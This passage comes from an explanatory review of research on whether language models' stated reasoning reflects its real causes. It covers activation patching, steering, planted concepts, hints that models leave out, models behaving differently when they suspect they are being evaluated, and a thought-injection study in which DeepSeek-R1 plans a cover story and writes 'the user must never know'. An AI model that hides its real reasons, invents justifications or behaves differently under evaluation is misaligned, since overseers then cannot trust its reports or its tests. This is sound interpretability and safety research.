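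Von Recum and colleagues' results also suggest that unfamiliar text isn't always a problem. When one model continued another's altered trace, recovery depended mostly on which model was continuing. QwQ-32B recovered 99.3% of the time from its own traces and 97.1% of the time from the smallest model's. But paraphrasing a whole trace did reduce accuracy, so a large amount of unfamiliar wording can matter even when one inserted step doesn't.

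An off-policy edit that changes the output is good evidence that the model can respond to such text, but it doesn't show that the model's own sentence had the same influence. If the edit has no effect, the model may have discounted the text because it was out of place. On-policy edits avoid that problem but can test only text the model is likely to generate. If the model cites clause 14 in 99 of 100 continuations, the single exception is too few for a useful comparison, and sampling more exceptions could take a lot of compute.

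In an on-policy test of the warehouse agent, the experimenter would cut the run just before the sentence about the fridge and let the agent continue many times from the same records and earlier text. The experimenter would then compare the queries that follow a claim about a fridge with those that follow a claim about the warehouse. In an off-policy test, the experimenter would insert each claim by hand at the same point. In both tests, the claim should say only where the boards are, because a sentence such as "I'll search the fridge" would already contain the decision.

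## Changing the model's internal states

Deleting the sentence about the fridge can't rule out that an earlier internal state caused both the sentence and the query. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change either the activations or the weights that produce them.

### Patching, steering and unlearning

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers yes about the twelve-clause lease but no about a version with an added clause that forbids subletting. An experimenter saves the activations h from the second run, at one layer and on the last word of the question, and puts them in the same place in the first run:

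h(first lease) ← h(second lease)

If the model now answers no, the copied activations were enough to reverse the answer, even though the first lease still doesn't mention subletting. Patching estimates how the model would have answered about this lease if this part of its internal state had matched its state for the other lease. The copied activations may also reflect unrelated differences between the leases, so the two leases should be as similar as possible.

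*Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual formula:

h̃ = h + λv

Here v is a direction that the experimenter takes to correspond to a concept, and λ sets how much of v is added to h. If h is (2, 1), v is (0, 3) and λ is 0.5, the new state is (2, 2.5). Researchers often find v by averaging a model's activations for texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't.

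Steering tests approximately what the model would do if it represented the concept more strongly, or less strongly when λ is negative. It doesn't specify what the concept applies to, so strengthening "permission" might change how the model represents clause 14, the landlord's attitude or the tone of the user's message. Strong steering can also stop the model from working properly, so researchers need to check that its output still makes sense.

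*Unlearning* changes the weights through further training to make the model less likely to produce a particular piece of information. It approximates how the model would answer without that information. The method is better suited to reasons that draw on stored knowledge than to clause 14, because the model may have made up the clause during the conversation and have nothing about it stored in its weights.

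Tutek and colleagues (2025) used this method on written reasoning in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They had a model write a reasoning trace, made it unlearn the information in one step, and then asked for the answer again without a trace. They tested four models on five sets of multiple-choice questions that require several facts, and checked that unlearning left answers to other questions mostly intact. Unlearning a key step often changed the answer. Traces written after unlearning also supported different answers.

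A changed answer suggests that the original answer depended on stored information that also appeared in the step. The test can work for a false step too, if the model learned the falsehood in training. But it doesn't show that *writing* the step affected the answer, because the model answered without writing it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have reached it another way or may not have fully unlearned the step.

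### Known and unknown names

A model may sometimes invent facts because an internal signal falsely indicates that it knows the subject. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They split the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a familiar name, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

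Two of their questions asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model answered "basketball" to the first and declined to answer the second, because it didn't know of a Michael Batkin. The part of the network responsible works roughly as follows:

1. A question from a user activates features for being unable to answer. These are on by default.
2. A familiar name activates features for known people and things, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
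3. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known" features, so the "can't answer" features stay on and the model declines.

When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and claimed that he played chess. They had changed only an internal state that represented, roughly, that the model knew the answer. This was false, because the model had learned nothing new about Batkin.

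The same mechanism may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't recall his papers. This explanation is more tentative than the result for Batkin, where the researchers produced the false signal themselves.

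*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found similar directions by asking models about films, cities, sports players and songs. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The researchers found the directions in a base model, which lacks the additional training that makes a chatbot, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism. Steering also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the text, where the model starts its answer.

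These results separate why the model answered from why it gave a particular answer. The false signal of familiarity explains why the model said something about Batkin, but not why it said "chess", which presumably came from other associations. If the model had then cited a tournament to justify "chess", it would still have answered because of the false signal about its own knowledge, not because of the tournament.

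The model might cite Clause 14 for a similar reason. Residential leases are familiar documents, and this familiarity could suppress a reply that the lease doesn't mention subletting. But both experiments tested facts that a model has to recall, and nobody has shown that the same circuit operates when the source, like this lease, is in the model's context.

### A word that the model didn't choose

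A model can also cite an intention that it never had. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. The experimenter *prefills* the model's reply, which means writing the start of it so that it appears in the conversation as the model's own. The prefilled word, such as "bread", is unrelated to the question. When asked about the odd reply, the model normally says that it was an accident.

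In a second version, the experimenter adds a direction representing bread to the model's activations on the text before the reply, without changing the words of the conversation. The model is then more likely to accept "bread" as what it meant to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

When the model says it meant to say "bread", it claims that its own intention led to the word. But the experimenter typed the word in both versions, so no intention of the model's produced it, and the cited intention can't have caused anything. The planted representation did exist, and it changed what the model said about the word. The text was identical in both versions, so a difference in wording can't explain this result, whereas it could in many tests that edit a reasoning trace.

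The test is also unusual because planting a concept puts something in the model's cached activations that it couldn't recompute from the tokens. The model's answer shows whether it uses its earlier activations or only the text of the conversation. Shkolnikov's models, by contrast, explained random choices that appeared in their text as though they had made those choices for a reason.

The planted direction represents bread, though, and may not represent an intention to say "bread". The model may accept the word because it fits the model's earlier state, as a person who had been thinking about lunch might accept an odd slip of the tongue. The planted state also came too late to cause the word, but it affected the model's post-hoc explanation of it. The experiment therefore shows that a false report about an intention can have an internal cause, but not that a represented intention guides what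 a model does next.

Researchers disagree about how much of the content of a planted state a model can detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) took a related experiment from Lindsey's study and repeated it on large open models. They planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The models could often detect a disturbance but could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect the disturbance than to name the right concept.

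Lindsey reports that models can sometimes correctly identify a concept planted in their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, supports the weaker claim that models can notice that a concept has been planted. Their models detected planted concepts at a moderate rate and never reported one when there was none. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character it had acquired in later training.

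Lederman and Mahowald's objection applies only partly to the prefill experiment, because the model doesn't have to name the planted concept. The word is already in the conversation, so the model only has to detect whether its earlier state matches the word. Planting an unrelated concept would test whether the match matters. If planting "apple" made the model accept "bread" just as often as planting "bread" did, the model would be reacting to a general disturbance. If only planting "bread" had this effect, the effect would depend on the content of the planted state.

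### The suspicion of being tested

A model's thought "this is a test" can also be false. AI developers worry about this thought because, if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test is a poor predictor of its behavior elsewhere.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable situations from real use at OpenAI, taken from anonymised logs of its programming agent, Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

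In the real cases, the models' suspicion that they were being tested was false. Those percentages don't describe Codex use in general, because the researchers chose cases that resembled the test. The percentages also include only suspicions that the models wrote down, as Exame (2026) points out. A model could represent a situation as a test without writing that it is one, or could write that it is a test without that thought affecting its actions.

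All six models respected warnings *less* often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what people usually fear, which is that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that what mattered was what the models thought the test was for. Infobae gives these success rates for attempts at the test:

| What the model took the test to measure | Warnings respected |
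|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions planted in its material (incorrect) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted attack has a reason to ignore it. That reason would be false, but it could still explain why the model failed the test. Success rates alone can't show that it does, because odd wording in the warning might have caused both the mistake and the failure.

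Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised performance substantially, and naming the incorrect one lowered it. This is good evidence that a false claim about a test's purpose can change what an agent does. But the researchers supplied the claim in text, so the result doesn't show that a suspicion the models formed themselves would have as large an effect. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

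Newer models may react to simply being told that they are in a test. In a short and openly tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line was true, but it also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it isn't quite the same as Hsu and Arnesen's bare statement.

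Some researchers have changed a model's internal suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work from 2025 in which Hua and colleagues edited a model's activations, shifting its behavior away from how it acted in tests and toward how it acted in ordinary use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and that adding it reduced such behavior. In those cases the suspicion seems to have restrained the models. It could do so even if it were false, because the edits changed how a model represented its situation without changing the situation itself.

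These findings don't contradict the OpenAI study, because the direction of the effect of believing it is being tested depends on what else the model believes. A model that thinks the test is about harmful behavior will probably avoid harm, while one that thinks it is about planted instructions may dismiss a real warning.

Showing that an edit changes only the suspicion is harder. In the sycophancy study, the researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, along directions meant to represent sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This increased signs of evaluation awareness about as much as steering along directions meant to represent scheming. A change in behavior after either edit therefore wouldn't show which concept caused it. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect evaluation awareness may be responding to the format of the prompt.

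*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, compared steering a model's activations with adding statements to its prompt. The model was trained to produce a particular marker when it took the prompt for an evaluation. Adding a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Steering worked less well than changing the prompt.

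### When text moves an action more than activations do

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in an agent playing a simple game. GPT-OSS-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down through a grid. At every step, it received the whole grid as text.

To test the effect of reasoning text, the researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the start of the reasoning trace from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. Across 396 pairs, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Results were similar whether they transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the trace.

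The shortest transplants are the most relevant to invented facts. The traces usually began by describing the grid, and the first mention of a possible move typically came 30% of the way through, so a transplanted opening would often have described a position the agent wasn't in without proposing a move. If so, a false description of the agent's surroundings was enough to change its choice, even though the true grid was still in the prompt.

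The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain because the decisions in the transplant experiment may not have been typical. When the model reasoned normally, it gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the trace. It is odd that a transplanted opening favored a move more strongly than the model's own opening did with the matching grid.

Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. But the added sentence stated the decision, as the ban on Einstein did, so this result shows little about reasons.

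Edits to the activations had much less effect. The researchers changed the state of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning:

| Edit to the activations | Model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the state with that from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing the whole state of those tokens, at the most effective layer | 20.8% |

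Text can affect a move only through the activations it produces, so this result doesn't show that the text matters and the internal states don't. The edits also differed greatly in size. A transplanted trace could replace hundreds of tokens, whereas the activation edits changed at most 12 and left the rest of the original reasoning in the model's context. The researchers chose those 12 because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, but a state that records this may not determine which move the model prefers. Okcu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers and edits they tried, and say that the information at that site might still have a causal role.

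Their other measurements compare what the model seemed to represent with what it did. They used probes to estimate where the agent represented itself as being, and estimated from its past choices how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value the agent gave up by not making the best move for its represented position:

R = max E[value after move a′] − E[value after the move it made]

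The maximum is over the four possible moves, and E averages over the positions to which the probes assign some probability. Suppose the probes assign all the probability to one position, and the agent values the cell on the left at 5 and the cell on the right at 3. Moving right then gives a gap of 2.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the agent's moves agreed better with its represented position. However, that representation became harder to read. On positions left out of their training, the probes found the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

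In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a move but chose that move in a separate run. The model may have represented the wall when the researchers asked about it and not when it chose the move, so these examples may not show Broersen's disconnect between knowledge and behavior, although they resemble it.

The researchers also identified 753 decisions with a sentence in which the model settled on its move. In 99.87% of them, the model's preference had become stable before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. Reasons written in between didn't change the preferred move, though some may have helped to keep it stable.

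### Interventions that change what they measure

If a model notices an edit and works around it, the experiment measures the workaround. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens even in simple addition. They gave GPT-OSS-20b sums of two three-digit numbers and put its reasoning into a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the model first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed one digit in a step, for example 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641.

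On average, the next result followed the edit in 39.3% of cases. Near the end of the trace, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original. A researcher might conclude that the model often ignores its written steps.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the edit itself had made the model stop relying on the step. To test this, they recorded the attention patterns from 20 other sums without edits and forced the model to use those patterns while it read an edited step. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from sums with edits. The table gives the results for the second addition in the trace.

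| Attention while reading the edited step | Result followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to a pattern from edited sums | 14.7% |
| Fixed to a pattern from ordinary sums | 73.3% |

With its attention fixed to the ordinary pattern, the model relied on the written number most of the time, but it mostly did not when its attention could adjust. The comparison with patterns from edited sums makes it unlikely that fixing the attention was enough to cause this difference. In another experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers altered the number's representation partway through the network, and the result followed the edit most often when they edited the middle layers. They suggest that by then the model had passed the point where it would detect the problem but had not yet determined a result.

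The researchers also let the model continue freely after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations by hand:

- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but then gave the right total anyway.
- In 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step that made the wrong number fit the right total.
- In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong total.

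When the model added a step to keep the total the same, it wrote a reason to fit an answer it had already reached. The explicit corrections are ambiguous. The model may have checked the sum, or it may have made the correction because the altered number didn't lead to the total it already had.

Kang and colleagues conclude that experiments may be unable, in general, to confirm how a model works when nobody is interfering with it. They cite research showing that backup parts can hide a part's normal role, and that editing a part that normally does nothing can activate a dormant pathway, making the part look important. Dormant pathways could affect the experiments on known names and prefilled words, since a planted state may have effects that no natural state has.

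Kang and colleagues' own result depends on the kind of intervention they distrust. They forced the model to use attention from a different sum, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, so the 73.3% figure doesn't measure how often the model relies on a step without intervention. The sums were also easy enough for the model to do without writing anything, so it had a correct answer to return to. Kang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in harder tasks because each step is still easy, but they didn't test this.

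The objection applies most to off-policy edits that have no effect, and less to resampling. Patching between natural runs also avoids inserting an obvious mistake, although it can still combine activations that would not normally occur together.

A test that inserted a visible error could underestimate the influence of the warehouse agent's claim about a fridge, because the agent had no obvious cue to turn its attention away from that claim. A fairer test would plant a location the agent couldn't yet check, and compare its query with the one from a run in which its internal state represented a different but equally uncertain location.

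## Stated reasons that leave out or replace the real cause

Some studies start with a known influence on a model's answers, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Researchers either plant the influence or identify a bias from a pattern in the answers.

A reason given in a reasoning trace before the answer could have helped to cause the answer, but an explanation given afterwards can only report the cause, correctly or incorrectly. Suppose the warehouse agent had searched the warehouse because its internal state placed the boards there, and had said so afterwards. Its explanation would have been faithful, even though it came too late to cause the search.

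But a reason written before the answer doesn't necessarily cause it. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model can write its reasoning when the conclusion is already inevitable. They call such reasoning "post-hoc" even though it precedes the answer, and say it can still be faithful.

People also give false explanations of their own choices without realising it, which psychologists call *confabulation*. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the right, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Anyone who cited better quality was citing a difference that didn't exist.

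In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a related effect, now called *choice blindness*. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they were holding. Some cited features that only this face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the other one.

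### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When the rewards in further training made models use hints more, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

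Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning depended on the hint. The share of these cases judged to depend on the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

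DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the provider may have updated the model between the two studies. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends on the scoring standard. A second method first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models. The table gives the percentage of influenced cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

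| What the hint said | Claude judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

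Nearly all the traces influenced by the professor mentioned him, but the Claude judge classified only about half of them as relying on his opinion. A model can mention an influence and then present another consideration as its reason.

These hints also illustrate how a claim about a nonexistent fact can change an answer. There had been no earlier conversation, yet the sentence about it appears to have changed hundreds of answers. A trace that included "I chose C last time, so I'll choose it again" would cite something that never happened but correctly report what changed the answer. Replacing that reason with a true statement about chemistry would let the trace pass a fact-check, but it could misreport the cause.

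Some of the switches may have been due to chance, because Young ran each version only once. In those cases, nothing is missing from a trace that doesn't mention the hint, since the hint had no influence. When the only change was to list the target answer first, models switched to it 186 times. If models would have switched as often without any hint, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches attributed to the earlier conversation. This is probably an overestimate, since the new position may have had some effect.

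Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. That seems too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply may leave out all of the reasoning, including the hint. A user who sees only such a reply still doesn't learn about the hint.

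The results also do not suggest that models mainly hide influences that would look bad. Models acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access at the highest rate, although its wording also told them to use the information. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### The same answer to opposite questions

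Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without planting any. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. Each model reasoned through each question ten times.

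For example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and it correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, its stated reason was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other, and it wrongly answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

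One contradictory pair could be a slip, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. The table gives the rates of unfaithful pairs for some of the models.

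| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning trace | 0.04 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Reasoning models did better as a group, but newer models weren't always better than their predecessors, as with the two Claude Sonnet models without reasoning traces. The lowest rates are also uncertain, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous.

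In the unfaithful pairs, models most commonly changed the facts. A model might give a film one release date when asked whether it came out later than another film, and a different date when asked the reverse question, so that both dates supported the same answer. For a typical model, the facts changed without the argument changing in about half of the unfaithful pairs, and the argument changed without the facts changing in 18%.

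Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often leaned towards an answer and then found support for it. As evidence, they report that probes could partly detect the lean before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. In that case, the false date would be a cause of the answer. The probe result doesn't rule this out, because an early lean towards "no" could make the model more likely to recall a date that supports "no", and that date could then lead to the answer.

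With a higher limit on reasoning tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left fewer questions undecided but sometimes hallucinated reasons for a yes or no. With up to 1,024 tokens, it failed to reach an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, in many cases because it said it lacked information. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs at the higher limit included a question that the model had left undecided at least once at the lower limit.

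The same researchers found another kind of missing cause in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. One problem was to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of values for *n* = 2, and then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" no other value of *n* worked. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. When the researchers showed this step to the model in a separate conversation, it identified the step as invalid. Something other than the written argument must have led to the right answer, perhaps a guess or a calculation that the model didn't write down.

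### Asking about an injected reason

In Thought Injection, Hao and colleagues inserted text into a model's reasoning that banned an expected item from its list, and the model usually left the item out. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned that item. A judge model counted the reply as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 sampled replies. The table gives the disclosure rates.

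| Model | Absurd reason (%) | Plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |

Many of the other replies gave a different reason, for example that the list was meant to cover a range of fields. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 justified leaving out Einstein by reasoning that his main work, from 1905 to 1915, was "technically pre-20th-century". It made this false claim only after writing the list, so the claim can't have caused the omission. The claim could still affect later replies, for instance if the user then asked for the greatest scientists of the 19th century.

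Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the injected reason. A model can conceal a reason only if it has access to it, and chat software often removes earlier reasoning traces before sending a conversation back to the model. Hao and colleagues don't state whether the main experiment kept these traces. If the traces were removed, the models saw only the list and the question, and were confabulating much as Shkolnikov's models did when they explained random choices.

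The traces were probably available in at least some cases. Qwen3-235B gave the absurd reason 17.9% of the time, and a model would be unlikely to say without the trace that it had left out Einstein because it hated humans. The high rates for plausible reasons are weaker evidence, since a model asked why it left out Coca-Cola might mention sugar without the trace.

The paper also prints two full conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 had the injected text available. In one, the model recalls the hatred of humans in its new trace, plans an academic-sounding excuse and adds that "the user must never know". That reply can fairly be called concealment. But the system prompt in both conversations had told the model that its reasoning was private and users couldn't see it without permission, and the injected text had presented the ban as the model's own decision. The model may have been continuing the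 role the researchers had written for it. In the other conversation, the model never mentions the hatred in its new trace and treats the omission as a deliberate provocation.

Researchers could separate concealment from confabulation by asking the model the same question with and without the earlier trace, using a system prompt that doesn't mention privacy. If the model left out the reason equally often in both versions, that would be evidence against concealment as the main explanation.

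The scoring is also a problem because the injected text included a decision as well as a reason, and the decision alone may have changed the list. If it did, a reply such as "I had already decided to leave him out" might accurately state the cause, but it wouldn't count as disclosure because it doesn't mention hatred of humans.

Hao and colleagues also leave unclear which runs their rates include. They first say that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but then report replies to it for all 30,000 altered runs. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of runs with a plausible reason, so in those runs it had no omission to explain. If the total includes them, its disclosure rate among actual omissions would be about 63% rather than 35.3%. For absurd reasons, the same correction would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate only from 5.1% to about 7%.

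### Signs of deception in the activations

Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations with directions meant to represent sycophancy, evil and dishonesty. With the absurd reasons, the highest correlations for any item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. They conclude that the false explanations reflect a structured internal pattern and aren't accidental.

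This is weak evidence of deception. The strongest match was with sycophancy, which would be unsurprising in any polite reply to a user who has just pointed out an omission. The figures are also the highest among 50 items, and some items should match fairly well by chance. The paper reports no comparison with honest explanations, such as the model's account of why an unaltered list omits some other scientist, so we can't tell whether the correlations are specific to false explanations.

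Even a clear match with the dishonesty direction wouldn't show that the model represented the injected reason as the true one and withheld it. A better experiment would keep the trace available, reduce the activations along that direction, and test whether the model disclosed the reason more often. Qwen3-8B disclosed the absurd reason in only 1% of cases, which leaves plenty of room for an increase.

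### Whether silence about a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any explanation in words must compress an enormous calculation, so it leaves out some of what mattered. In their own hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the traces that led to a hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then examined those traces in other ways.

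Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed a substantial share of the answers. They also applied Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method to traces where the model gave the same answer without reasoning. In at least half of these traces from Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning one of the steps changed the answer. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern and was more sensitive to removing the text and less sensitive to unlearning its steps. Their judge for detecting mentions was unreliable, but these results held when they kept only traces that contained no words from the hint.

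If a trace is merely incomplete, the model might mention the hint on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those whose traces mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in the metadata or in black squares marking an answer, more attempts changed the small models' scores little. The larger Qwen-3-32B, which writes a reasoning trace, scored higher with more attempts for all three kinds of hint.

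These scores overstate how often a user would see the hint mentioned. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally reads one trace, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models were faithful only at random, the scores should rise similarly for every kind of hint. But the scores for metadata hints would also stay nearly flat if a model almost never mentioned the metadata, so different rates of mention could explain the whole pattern.

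Their mediation results are stronger, since they show that reasoning can transmit a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. In the small models, metadata mostly affected the answer directly, whereas the black squares worked more through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this is because metadata reveals the answer, leaving the reasoning little role except to justify it. Reasoning could affect the answer by lowering the probability of the other options as well as by raising that of the hinted one. A professor's hint might therefore affect the answer through reasoning that cites a nonexistent fault in another option.

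The reply shows that reasoning that leaves out a hint can still affect a model's output. It is less successful in defending that reasoning as an explanation, because leaving out a decisive hint makes a trace less faithful, even when every sentence in the trace affected the output.

### Invented reasons that pass on an influence

An invented reason can therefore help cause an answer while hiding what prompted it. In the leading-prompt example, the tenant's confidence makes the model more likely to cite the invented clause 14, and citing it makes the model more likely to answer yes. If the trace never mentions the tenant's confidence, a reader will think the answer came from the lease.

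Correcting the model about clause 14 might not change its answer in this case, because the leading question would still be there and could produce the same answer directly or through another invented fact, such as an email from the landlord. Removing the leading words after the model has written the trace might not change the answer either, because the trace would still contain the sentence about clause 14. For the same reason, the traces that Macar and colleagues transplanted into prompts without the hint still made the hinted answer more likely.

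In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, a bias towards answering no may have led the model to give a false release date, which then led it to answer no. An experimenter could test this by stopping the model just after it wrote the date, substituting the different date it had given for the reversed question, and requesting an answer immediately. If the answer changed with the date, that would show that the invented date could pass the bias on to the answer. If the model still answered no, the bias was probably enough to produce that answer without the false date.

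### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Some recent studies test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answers to slightly different questions, without planting a hint or editing the reasoning. For example, if a model attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's age, it should be less likely to give that diagnosis to a younger patient whose other details are similar.

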